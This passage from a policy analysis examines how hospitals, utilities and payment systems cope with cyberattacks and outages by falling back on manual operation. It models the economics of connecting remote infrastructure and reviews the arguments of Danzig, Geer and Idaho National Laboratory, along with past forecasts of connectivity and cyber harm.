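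Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths there. But *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, cites a much worse result for cardiac arrests. At hospitals near one that was attacked, the share of these patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Such cases are rare, so the percentages are based on few patients. Both findings could be right, because patients in cardiac arrest cannot tolerate the delay that most others can. Rural patients are less able to rely on neighbouring hospitals, because the nearest unaffected one is four to seven times as far away.

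Paper replaces some hospital systems much better than others. A nurse can write down a temperature, but a radiotherapy machine needs the patient's digital treatment plan and a record of the doses already given. After attacks on a radiotherapy supplier, Yale New Haven Health had more than 200 cancer patients it could not treat for over a week, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*. Another centre was attacked on a Monday and by Friday had restored enough of its systems to treat 40 patients. Straw and colleagues found reports of clinicians reconstructing chemotherapy doses from memory.

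Large hospitals usually respond to outages by postponing care that can wait. The University of Mississippi Medical Center cancelled appointments and elective surgery for nine days after an attack in February 2026 (Dilworth, 2026, *Months after UMMC cyberattack, questions persist about patient data and systems improvements*). According to Cybersecurity Dive, it had lost access to its electronic records and had limited phone and email, and its clinics reopened once staff could see the records again. A Los Angeles hospital lost 10 days in 2016, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*.

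In February 2024, Romanian officials ordered more than 100 hospitals to disconnect from the internet while ransomware spread through a shared medical program. Tidy (2026), in *How 100 hospitals switched to pen and paper to defeat a national cyber-attack*, reports that disconnecting them stopped the hackers. Laboratories sent results on paper, and doctors registered patients in spreadsheets on computers that still worked offline. Some doctors said the change was easier because Romanian hospitals had gone digital fairly recently, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. If they are right, hospitals might cope less well with the same order in 2034.

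A hospital that copes well on its own can still run out of supplies if a supplier's network fails. When an attack in March 2026 shut down the network of Stryker, an American medical device maker, hospitals had to postpone operations because they lacked surgical supplies and custom implants, according to the Berlin research institute SWP (2026).

Accidental outages are often shorter. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used internet scans of hospital networks, already running to detect ransomware, and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. About 58% of the hospital services they timed were back within six hours, and 8% were out for more than 48. At least a fifth of the disrupted services,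 such as access to medical scans, directly concerned patients. The network scans could detect which services stopped responding but not whether anyone came to harm.

Technicians had to go to each crashed computer and repair it manually because they could not send the fix over the network. Organisations with few local staff therefore waited longer.

### Who has a plan, and who has practised it?

Industrial companies publish few results from their drills, so we have to rely on surveys. In 2023, 56% of respondents to the SANS Institute survey said they had documented and exercised a plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident.

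This probably overstates how many could work by hand. Only 52% of the same respondents had a dedicated incident response plan for their industrial systems, so at least a few claimed a practised fallback without having such a plan. "Reduced" capacity may also mean that half the computers still work. The question set no minimum duration, so a company that ran one pump by hand for an afternoon could answer yes.

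SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) has newer figures on recovery but none on manual plans. Of the organisations that had an incident, 40% suffered disruption to operations and 19% took more than a month to fix everything. That 19% is about 14 organisations, and some of them may have been running normally while they cleaned up. But a plan for an afternoon of manual operation would have been little use to any plant that lost its controls for the whole month. Regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects. Practice in manual operation might explain some of that difference, but regulated companies also tend to be larger and better funded.

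### Copper lines, local staff and cash

A practised plan can also fail when the older equipment it relies on is gone. Copper telephone lines carry power from the exchange, so a basic phone works when the house has no electricity. A phone on a digital line stops working when the router loses power. British phone companies plan to finish closing the old network by the end of January 2027. The regulator, Ofcom, expects them to give customers who depend on a landline a way to make emergency calls for at least an hour during a power cut, which is much less than a copper line could often provide.

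About 1.8 million people in Britain use personal alarms that call for help, many of them over copper phone lines. In December 2023, after some alarms failed, the main phone companies agreed to pause moving customers off these lines against their will. Utilities also used copper lines to collect alarms from remote sites. If a water company replaces a site's copper line with a cellular modem, software can still reach the site, but a power cut that outlasts the batteries at the nearest mast can now disconnect it.

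Local staff disappear more gradually. Norsk Hydro could call on people who remembered the old methods because those people had retired recently enough to come back. Norway's power companies have a duty to keep local operation possible, but most infrastructure owners do not.

Payments are the clearest case of governments trying to rebuild a fallback. Swedes use cash for about one in ten purchases in shops. The Swedish central bank agreed with banks, card companies and retailers that, from July 2026, people should be able to pay by card for food, medicine and fuel during a communications failure lasting up to seven days. The shop's terminal checks the card's chip and the customer's code, stores the payment and sends it when the network returns. Until then, someone bears the risk that the customer's account can't cover it. The terminal also still needs electricity.

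Cash avoids both problems if the shop can open its till. In December 2024 a Swedish government inquiry recommended requiring some sellers of essential goods to accept it. Norway has gone further, and since October 2024 has required most staffed shops to take cash for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner. Such rules only help if people keep some cash at home, because cash machines need a network too.

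### How long people could run each service by hand

The estimates below are judgements, because only some of them have been tested in a real outage. They assume working local controls and a practised crew.

| Service | How long by hand | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping water from wells and tanks | Weeks | Enough people to visit every site |
| Switching a local electricity network | Weeks, perhaps months | Crews, vehicles and radios |
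| Treating water at a staffed plant | Weeks | Hand-set chemical doses and extra testing |
| Care on a hospital ward | Hours safely, weeks with more deaths | Missing records and slow test results |
| Airport check-in | Days, for fewer passengers | Space and staff at the desks |
| Card payments in shops | Up to a week, where banks allow it | Unpaid debts and electricity |
| Radiotherapy | Not at all | No paper version of the treatment plan |
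| Fast chemical reactions | Not at all | Seconds to respond, so the plant must shut down |
| Transfers between banks | Not at all at normal volumes | Far too many payments to process by hand |
| Home batteries that support the grid | Not at all as a group | More than 100,000 separate owners |

The longest estimates depend mostly on staffing. Some water utilities ran by hand for long periods after the July 2026 attacks, but a utility whose stations all fail together needs far more people than one that loses a single controller. Suppose a utility has 20 stations, someone must check each one every four hours, and a visit takes an hour including the drive. That makes 120 visits a day, or 15 eight-hour shifts. With weekends covered, the utility would need about 21 technicians to do the work of a control room that one or two people can run.

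## Economic arguments and forecasts for the next decade

Few utilities will pay 21 technicians to do what one or two people can do from a control room. Most accept some risk of attack in exchange for the saving. They keep the whole saving but bear only part of the damage when an attack succeeds.

### A simple model of the decision to connect

Suppose a remote link saves an operator *S* dollars a year. It also brings a yearly chance *p* of a damaging attack, which would cause a total loss *L*. The operator bears a share *a* of that loss, mostly as repairs and lost revenue. Other people bear the rest, for instance families who have to boil their water and restaurants that have to close. Connecting pays the operator if

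*S* > *a* × *p* × *L*

and pays society as a whole, the operator included, if

*S* > *p* × *L*

Suppose that at a hypothetical site *S* is $40,000, *p* is 2%, *L* is $5 million and *a* is 20%. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, of which the operator bears $20,000. A direct connection earns the operator $20,000 a year but costs society a net $60,000. A gateway that costs $15,000 a year and cuts the chance of an attack to 0.4% would reduce the expected loss to $20,000. The connection would then earn the operator $21,000 a year and society $5,000.

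Both are better off with the gateway, but the operator gains only $1,000 more from it than from an open modem. If the gateway cost $17,000, the operator would do better with the open modem, although society would still gain $3,000 from the gateway. Along with tight budgets, such small differences may help explain why direct exposure persists.

Suppose attackers improve and both probabilities double.

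| Yearly gain compared with isolation | Operator | Society | Operator, attacks doubled | Society, attacks doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | $20,000 | −$60,000 | $0 | −$160,000 |
| Connection through a gateway | $21,000 | $5,000 | $17,000 | −$15,000 |

The operator still wants the gateway, but society would now prefer isolation. With these numbers, society should isolate the site once the yearly chance of an attack through the gateway passes 0.5%, but the operator has no reason to do so until it passes 2.5%. A law that requires gateways does not address cases between these two thresholds.

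### What the model leaves out

The model treats each site separately, but one attack can hit many sites. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) describes the danger that a single failure spreads into a catastrophe. For example, 1,000 stations might sit behind the same make of gateway, each with a 0.4% yearly chance of an attack. If the attacks are independent, about four stations fail each year and neighbouring utilities can lend crews. If every attack uses a flaw that all the gateways share, all 1,000 stations fail together about once in 250 years. The average number of failures is the same, but in the second case nobody has crews to spare, so each failure does more damage.

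In his 2015 slides, *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, Danzig warns that criminals move to wherever resistance is weakest. A town that buys a gateway may therefore divert some of its attackers to the next town. If so, society gains less than the sum of each town's gains.

Leaving out safety biases the model the other way. A link that reports a burst main or a falling chlorine level prevents losses unrelated to hacking. If those savings were worth $20,000 a year at the invented site, society would again prefer the gateway, even with attacks doubled. However, most of this benefit comes from reading the equipment, for which a data diode would be enough.

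The least certain input is *p*, the yearly chance of a damaging attack. Nobody can say whether it is 0.4% or 0.8% for a real station, and in this example that difference determines whether society should keep the connection.

### The case for deliberate retreat

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made an early case for deliberately giving up some connections. His *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) starts from the premise that the features that make digital systems useful also make them vulnerable. Networks that let colleagues work together also let intruders in, and software that responds to any instruction is easy to subvert. Systems that let one user act alone remove the safeguard of needing several people's approval. In his summary, which appears in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, he adds that users commonly buy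 less protection than they could because security is expensive and inconvenient. Defenders also tend to lag behind attackers who keep adapting.

Danzig concluded that the government should sacrifice some digital benefits in the systems that national security depends on. It could reduce what those systems do, put people or non-digital parts into the chain of control, and plan for the systems to fail gradually. The policy would cover some private infrastructure, but he wanted regulators to leave non-critical systems alone.

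Dan Geer, a computer security specialist, argues in *A Rubicon* (2018) that risk comes from dependence and that dependence passes along chains. A town that never uses a cloud service may still depend on it through the company that delivers its chlorine. Since nobody can trace all these chains, people underestimate the total risk. Security improvements can make this worse, because a long period without incidents persuades people that they are safe, and they come to depend on the system more.

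A backup controller running the same software as the first has the same flaw, so it doesn't protect against a software failure the way a second pump protects against a worn bearing. The backup needs a different mechanism that won't fail for the same reason. Older manual equipment usually meets this requirement, and its owners have already paid for it. Rebuilding it after it has gone would be unaffordable, so Geer wants societies to keep an "accessible, continuously exercised analog option".

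Geer is strong on shared flaws but less convincing on cost, because manual equipment is little use without trained staff. But maintaining the ability to work by hand costs much less than working by hand every day. The invented utility with 20 stations needed 15 shifts for each day of manual operation, so a one-day drill every three months would take 60 shifts a year, about 1% of the labour of working by hand all year.

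### Idaho's method

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government engineering laboratory, has turned similar concerns into a method. Brent Stacey, one of its directors, gave four premises at a July 2016 hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *S. 3018, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2017). The first is that technology is changing faster than traditional defences can. The second is that skilled and patient attackers will get in. The third is that these attackers may know the digital equipment better than its owner, though the owner knows the physical process better. The fourth is that automation is so deeply embedded that a return to large-scale manual control is "simply not feasible".

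The laboratory's consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering starts from the worst possible outcome rather than a list of software flaws. At a pumping station, that might be a pressure surge that bursts the main. Engineers work out which equipment and people could cause it, plan the attack as an intruder would, and then change the design so that the attack can't produce that outcome. They might fit a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever the controller does.

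*Restoring Trust*, a book chapter on the method by an author from the laboratory, ranks the possible changes. The best is to remove the dangerous capability, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous, then adding a physical or engineered barrier, then setting rules for staff. Ordinary cybersecurity controls come last, as hard hats and gloves do in rankings of workplace safety measures.

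This approach mostly lowers *L*. Suppose the relief valve costs $3,000 a year and cuts the loss from an attack from $5 million to $1 million. With attacks doubled and the gateway in place, society gains $14,000 a year from the connection instead of losing $15,000. The operator gains $20,400 instead of $17,000, so it has a reason to buy the valve even if no law requires it, and the station stays reachable by software. Done well, the Idaho engineer's work may therefore strengthen the case for keeping the link.

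### From analog controls to a design strategy

Senators Angus King and Jim Risch proposed a bill in 2016 to fund research into less digital controls, after an attack on Ukraine's grid in which manual operation had limited the damage. King told the hearing that they wanted to add some analog devices and human steps at critical points, not to dumb down the grid. As a precedent, he cited the US Naval Academy, which had gone back to teaching navigation by the stars because a sextant can't be hacked.

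A later version of the bill proposed testing "analog and nondigital control systems", according to Utility Dive. The bill became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act, which the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)* summarises. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) describes a two-year, $10 million pilot and a $1.5 million working group. Companies would take part voluntarily, and no agency would gain new regulatory powers.

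The main results were documents. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists a national engineering strategy, a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, a reference design for electricity companies and 20 categories of vulnerability, but no analog controls installed at substations. The federal government had earlier spent $3.4 billion of stimulus money helping the industry install advanced grid technology, almost 300 times the sum authorised for the pilot and its working group.

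Engineers have shown some interest in the strategy. Its community of practice has 350 members from 175 companies, universities and other organisations, according to MRO's *Security Track Day 1* (2026). For comparison, the United States has about 900 electric cooperatives, which are only one kind of infrastructure operator. Joining the community is also weak evidence that a member has redesigned a plant.

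Even if operators adopted all three proposals, the share of infrastructure that software can reach might hardly fall. Danzig would strip down only the most important systems, Geer would keep manual alternatives alongside digital ones, and Idaho's engineers generally leave the digital controls in place.

### Why connection may keep growing

Rising wages make each remote link more valuable. In the invented example with attacks doubled, the gateway would again be worthwhile for society if it saved more than $55,000 a year. If the saving is all labour, wages would have to rise by about 3.2% a year to reach that level in ten years, if nothing else changed. The large savings that electricity and mining companies have reported suggest that many operators will install remote links before the benefits to society outweigh the costs.

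Renewable power creates a stronger need for software control. Grid operators have to match supply and demand continuously, and the output of wind and solar plants changes with the weather. In October 2025 the International Energy Agency forecast about 4,600 gigawatts of new renewable capacity between 2025 and 2030. Much of the balancing will come from batteries, car chargers and other equipment in people's homes, and coordinating 100,000 homes as the weather changes requires software. *Securing the Modern Grid* (Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2025), a report by Idaho researchers for the Department of Energy, describes a grid that is modernising to manage its resources more intelligently.

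A supporter of retreat could answer that some coordination needs no network, since inverters can adjust their output by sensing the grid's frequency and voltage locally. *Restoring Trust* favours small local grids that supply their own area and draw on the main grid only for extra power, so that a compromised one affects few people. But local sensing can't provide tomorrow's prices or weather forecast, so battery owners will probably want a network link as well.

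Security itself can require connections, for updates and for monitoring tools that send data to their makers. As AI finds flaws faster, a plant that installs updates once a year becomes easier to attack. Danzig's side replies that a simpler system needs fewer updates, and a mechanical pressure switch needs none. This is a good reason to choose simple equipment for a new plant, but it is little help to an owner whose existing controllers will be there for another 20 years.

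Air gaps also tend not to last. *Restoring Trust* lists suppliers' diagnostic connections and new managers who drop the old policy among the causes. King once recommended air-gapping the grid but no longer does. Even emergency shutdown systems, which were electromechanical relays in the 1960s, have lost much of their separation. From about 2000, many companies joined them to the ordinary controls to save money and avoid disputes between suppliers, although Exxon valued keeping them apart. In 2017 attackers reached a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety system with malware known as Triton or Trisis.

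That history shows that separation is hard to maintain, but not that it is useless. The same chapter calls air gaps a myth but says that trying to create one is worthwhile if it leaves fewer ways into the system.

### Redundancy and the rising cost of defence

At the 2016 hearing, Duane Highley, head of an Arkansas electricity cooperative, argued that the grid's spare capacity already protects it. Engineers designed the grid to survive storms and equipment failures, and in 2013 it withstood physical attacks on substations in California and Arkansas without any customer losing power. Geer's argument about copies only partly rebuts this. Spare lines help against bullets and ice, which damage one place at a time, but much less against someone who can send the same command to every substation.

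In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson makes a newer economic argument from the Idaho laboratory. He accepts that the profit motive favours connection, but argues that AI is making defence more expensive every year because operators need more tools, analysts and monitoring. A single redesign that limits the damage from an attack therefore looks cheaper by comparison. He doesn't want operators to disconnect everything.

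His argument works for an operator that has to defend itself properly, but one with a choice may respond differently. If the gateway's cost doubled to $30,000 in the original example, the operator would gain only $6,000 from using it, compared with $20,000 from an open modem. Higher defence costs could therefore increase direct exposure. Where the law forbids open modems, the operator would choose isolation only once the gateway cost more than $36,000 a year.

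### Forecasts and their record

Companies that sell network equipment have made some of the best-known forecasts of growth. Ericsson in 2010 and Cisco in 2011 each predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020. The market research company IoT Analytics counted about 22 billion in 2020, or 12 billion without phones, computers and similar devices. Geer, who had no commercial interest in the forecast, also used a high figure for the growth of connected devices, 35% a year. The narrower count rose 12% a year to about 21 billion in 2025, whereas growth of 35% a year would have brought it to 54 billion.

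Governments have been too optimistic about their own programmes. Britain planned to have energy suppliers offer every home and small business a smart meter by the end of 2020. Fewer than half of meters were smart by then, and about 70% were by mid-2025. Virtual power plants are groups of home batteries, thermostats and chargers that software controls together. In 2023 the US Department of Energy estimated that their capacity could grow from 30–60 gigawatts to 80–160 by 2030. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found 37.5 gigawatts in North America in 2025, up 14% in a year. At that rate the total would be about 71 gigawatts in 2030. Bitsight's projection of exposed industrial systems was also too high.

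Forecasts of disaster have also been too pessimistic. In 2021 Gartner, which sells advice to technology buyers, predicted that by 2025 attackers would have used operational technology to harm or kill people. No publicly confirmed attack on industrial controls had killed anyone by the end of 2025. In 2020 Gartner had predicted that 75% of chief executives would be personally liable for such incidents by 2024, but nothing close to that happened.

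Danzig's slides gave a more tentative list for the decade after 2015, under the warning that "we are driving in the dark". He was right to worry about power grids, since the first Ukrainian blackout came four months later. Criminals have attacked many hospitals, mostly for money. But during that decade, trust in the financial system did not collapse as he feared, and terrorists did not use hacked cars as weapons.

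| Forecast or goal | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion connected devices by 2020 (Ericsson, Cisco) | 2010–2011 | About 22 billion |
| Energy systems that keep critical functions going through a cyber incident by 2020 (US industry and government) | 2011 | Missed in at least one major case, Colonial Pipeline in 2021 |
| A smart meter offer to every British home and small business by 2020 | Before 2020 | Fewer than half of meters smart |
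| Attacks on industrial controls that harm or kill people by 2025 (Gartner) | 2021 | No publicly confirmed deaths |
| 80–160 gigawatts of US virtual power plants by 2030 | 2023 | Behind schedule |
| AI-driven operators in the control rooms of 40% of power and utility companies by 2027 (Gartner) | 2025 | Open |
| 39 billion connected devices, without phones and computers, by 2030 (IoT Analytics) | 2025 | Open |
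| A national infrastructure shutdown in a G20 country by 2028, caused by misconfigured AI (Gartner) | 2026 | Open |

The growth forecasts generally got the direction right but put the growth too early, often by five years or more. That is a reason to expect more connection by 2036, but less than the fastest projections suggest. The 40% forecast for AI in control rooms looks doubtful with a year left, since no vendor has published figures showing adoption on that scale. Gartner itself predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027.

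Device counts also include doorbells and loudspeakers, so they say little about infrastructure.

Geer predicted that the world would never again be as analog as it was in 2018. This has held for most infrastructure, but American voters have since moved further back to paper ballots. He also noted that Massachusetts was the only US state that required shops to take cash. New Jersey, Rhode Island and Colorado have since passed similar laws, so legislators can preserve an older system when enough voters still use it.

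### What would change the terms

Stricter liability would raise *a*, the operator's share of the loss. In the example with attacks doubled, the share would have to rise from 20% to more than 62.5% before the operator chose isolation over the gateway. A small town could not pay most of a $5 million loss, so the threat of a lawsuit might change little. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2022) argued for moving the burden from small businesses and local governments to large firms and national governments. The EU will take a step in that direction on 9 December 2026, when new product liability rules will let people claim compensation from a manufacturer for injury or property damage caused by defective software. The risk of such claims gives manufacturers a reason to build safer products, and also to keep a link for sending updates.

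If an insurance policy covers most of the loss and costs the same with or without a remote link, the operator has less reason to worry about the link. An exclusion puts the loss back on the operator. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that its insurers could not refuse to pay by calling the attack an act of war. Lloyd's of London now requires its insurers to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies. Insurers could also refuse to cover open modems, but they would probably accept gateways, which cut the expected loss by 80% in the example.

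Geer points out that people share risks willingly when nobody knows who will suffer next. If insurers could measure each utility's risk exactly and price it accordingly, the safest utilities would leave the pool and the weakest might find no cover, unless the government made everyone take part.

An attack with mass casualties would raise everyone's estimate of the loss, *L*. With the original probabilities and the gateway in place, society would prefer isolation once the loss passed $6.25 million, but the operator would prefer it only above $31 million. The pressure to disconnect would therefore come mainly from governments. The Ukraine attack led to modest research funding and the Colonial Pipeline attack led to network separation, but remote control continued after both. Neither attack directly killed anyone, so they are a poor guide to what voters would demand after hundreds of deaths.

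Much cheaper secure software would make more connections worthwhile. If the gateway cost $5,000 and was twice as effective, society would gain $15,000 a year from the connection even if attacks doubled. AI might make this possible, because manufacturers can use models like Anthropic's Mythos, which Steffenson treats mainly as a warning, to find flaws before they sell a product. South Korea's regulator relied on similar reasoning when it loosened its separation rule for banks. The benefit would reach banks much sooner than pumping stations, where many of the controllers now in use will still be running in 2036.
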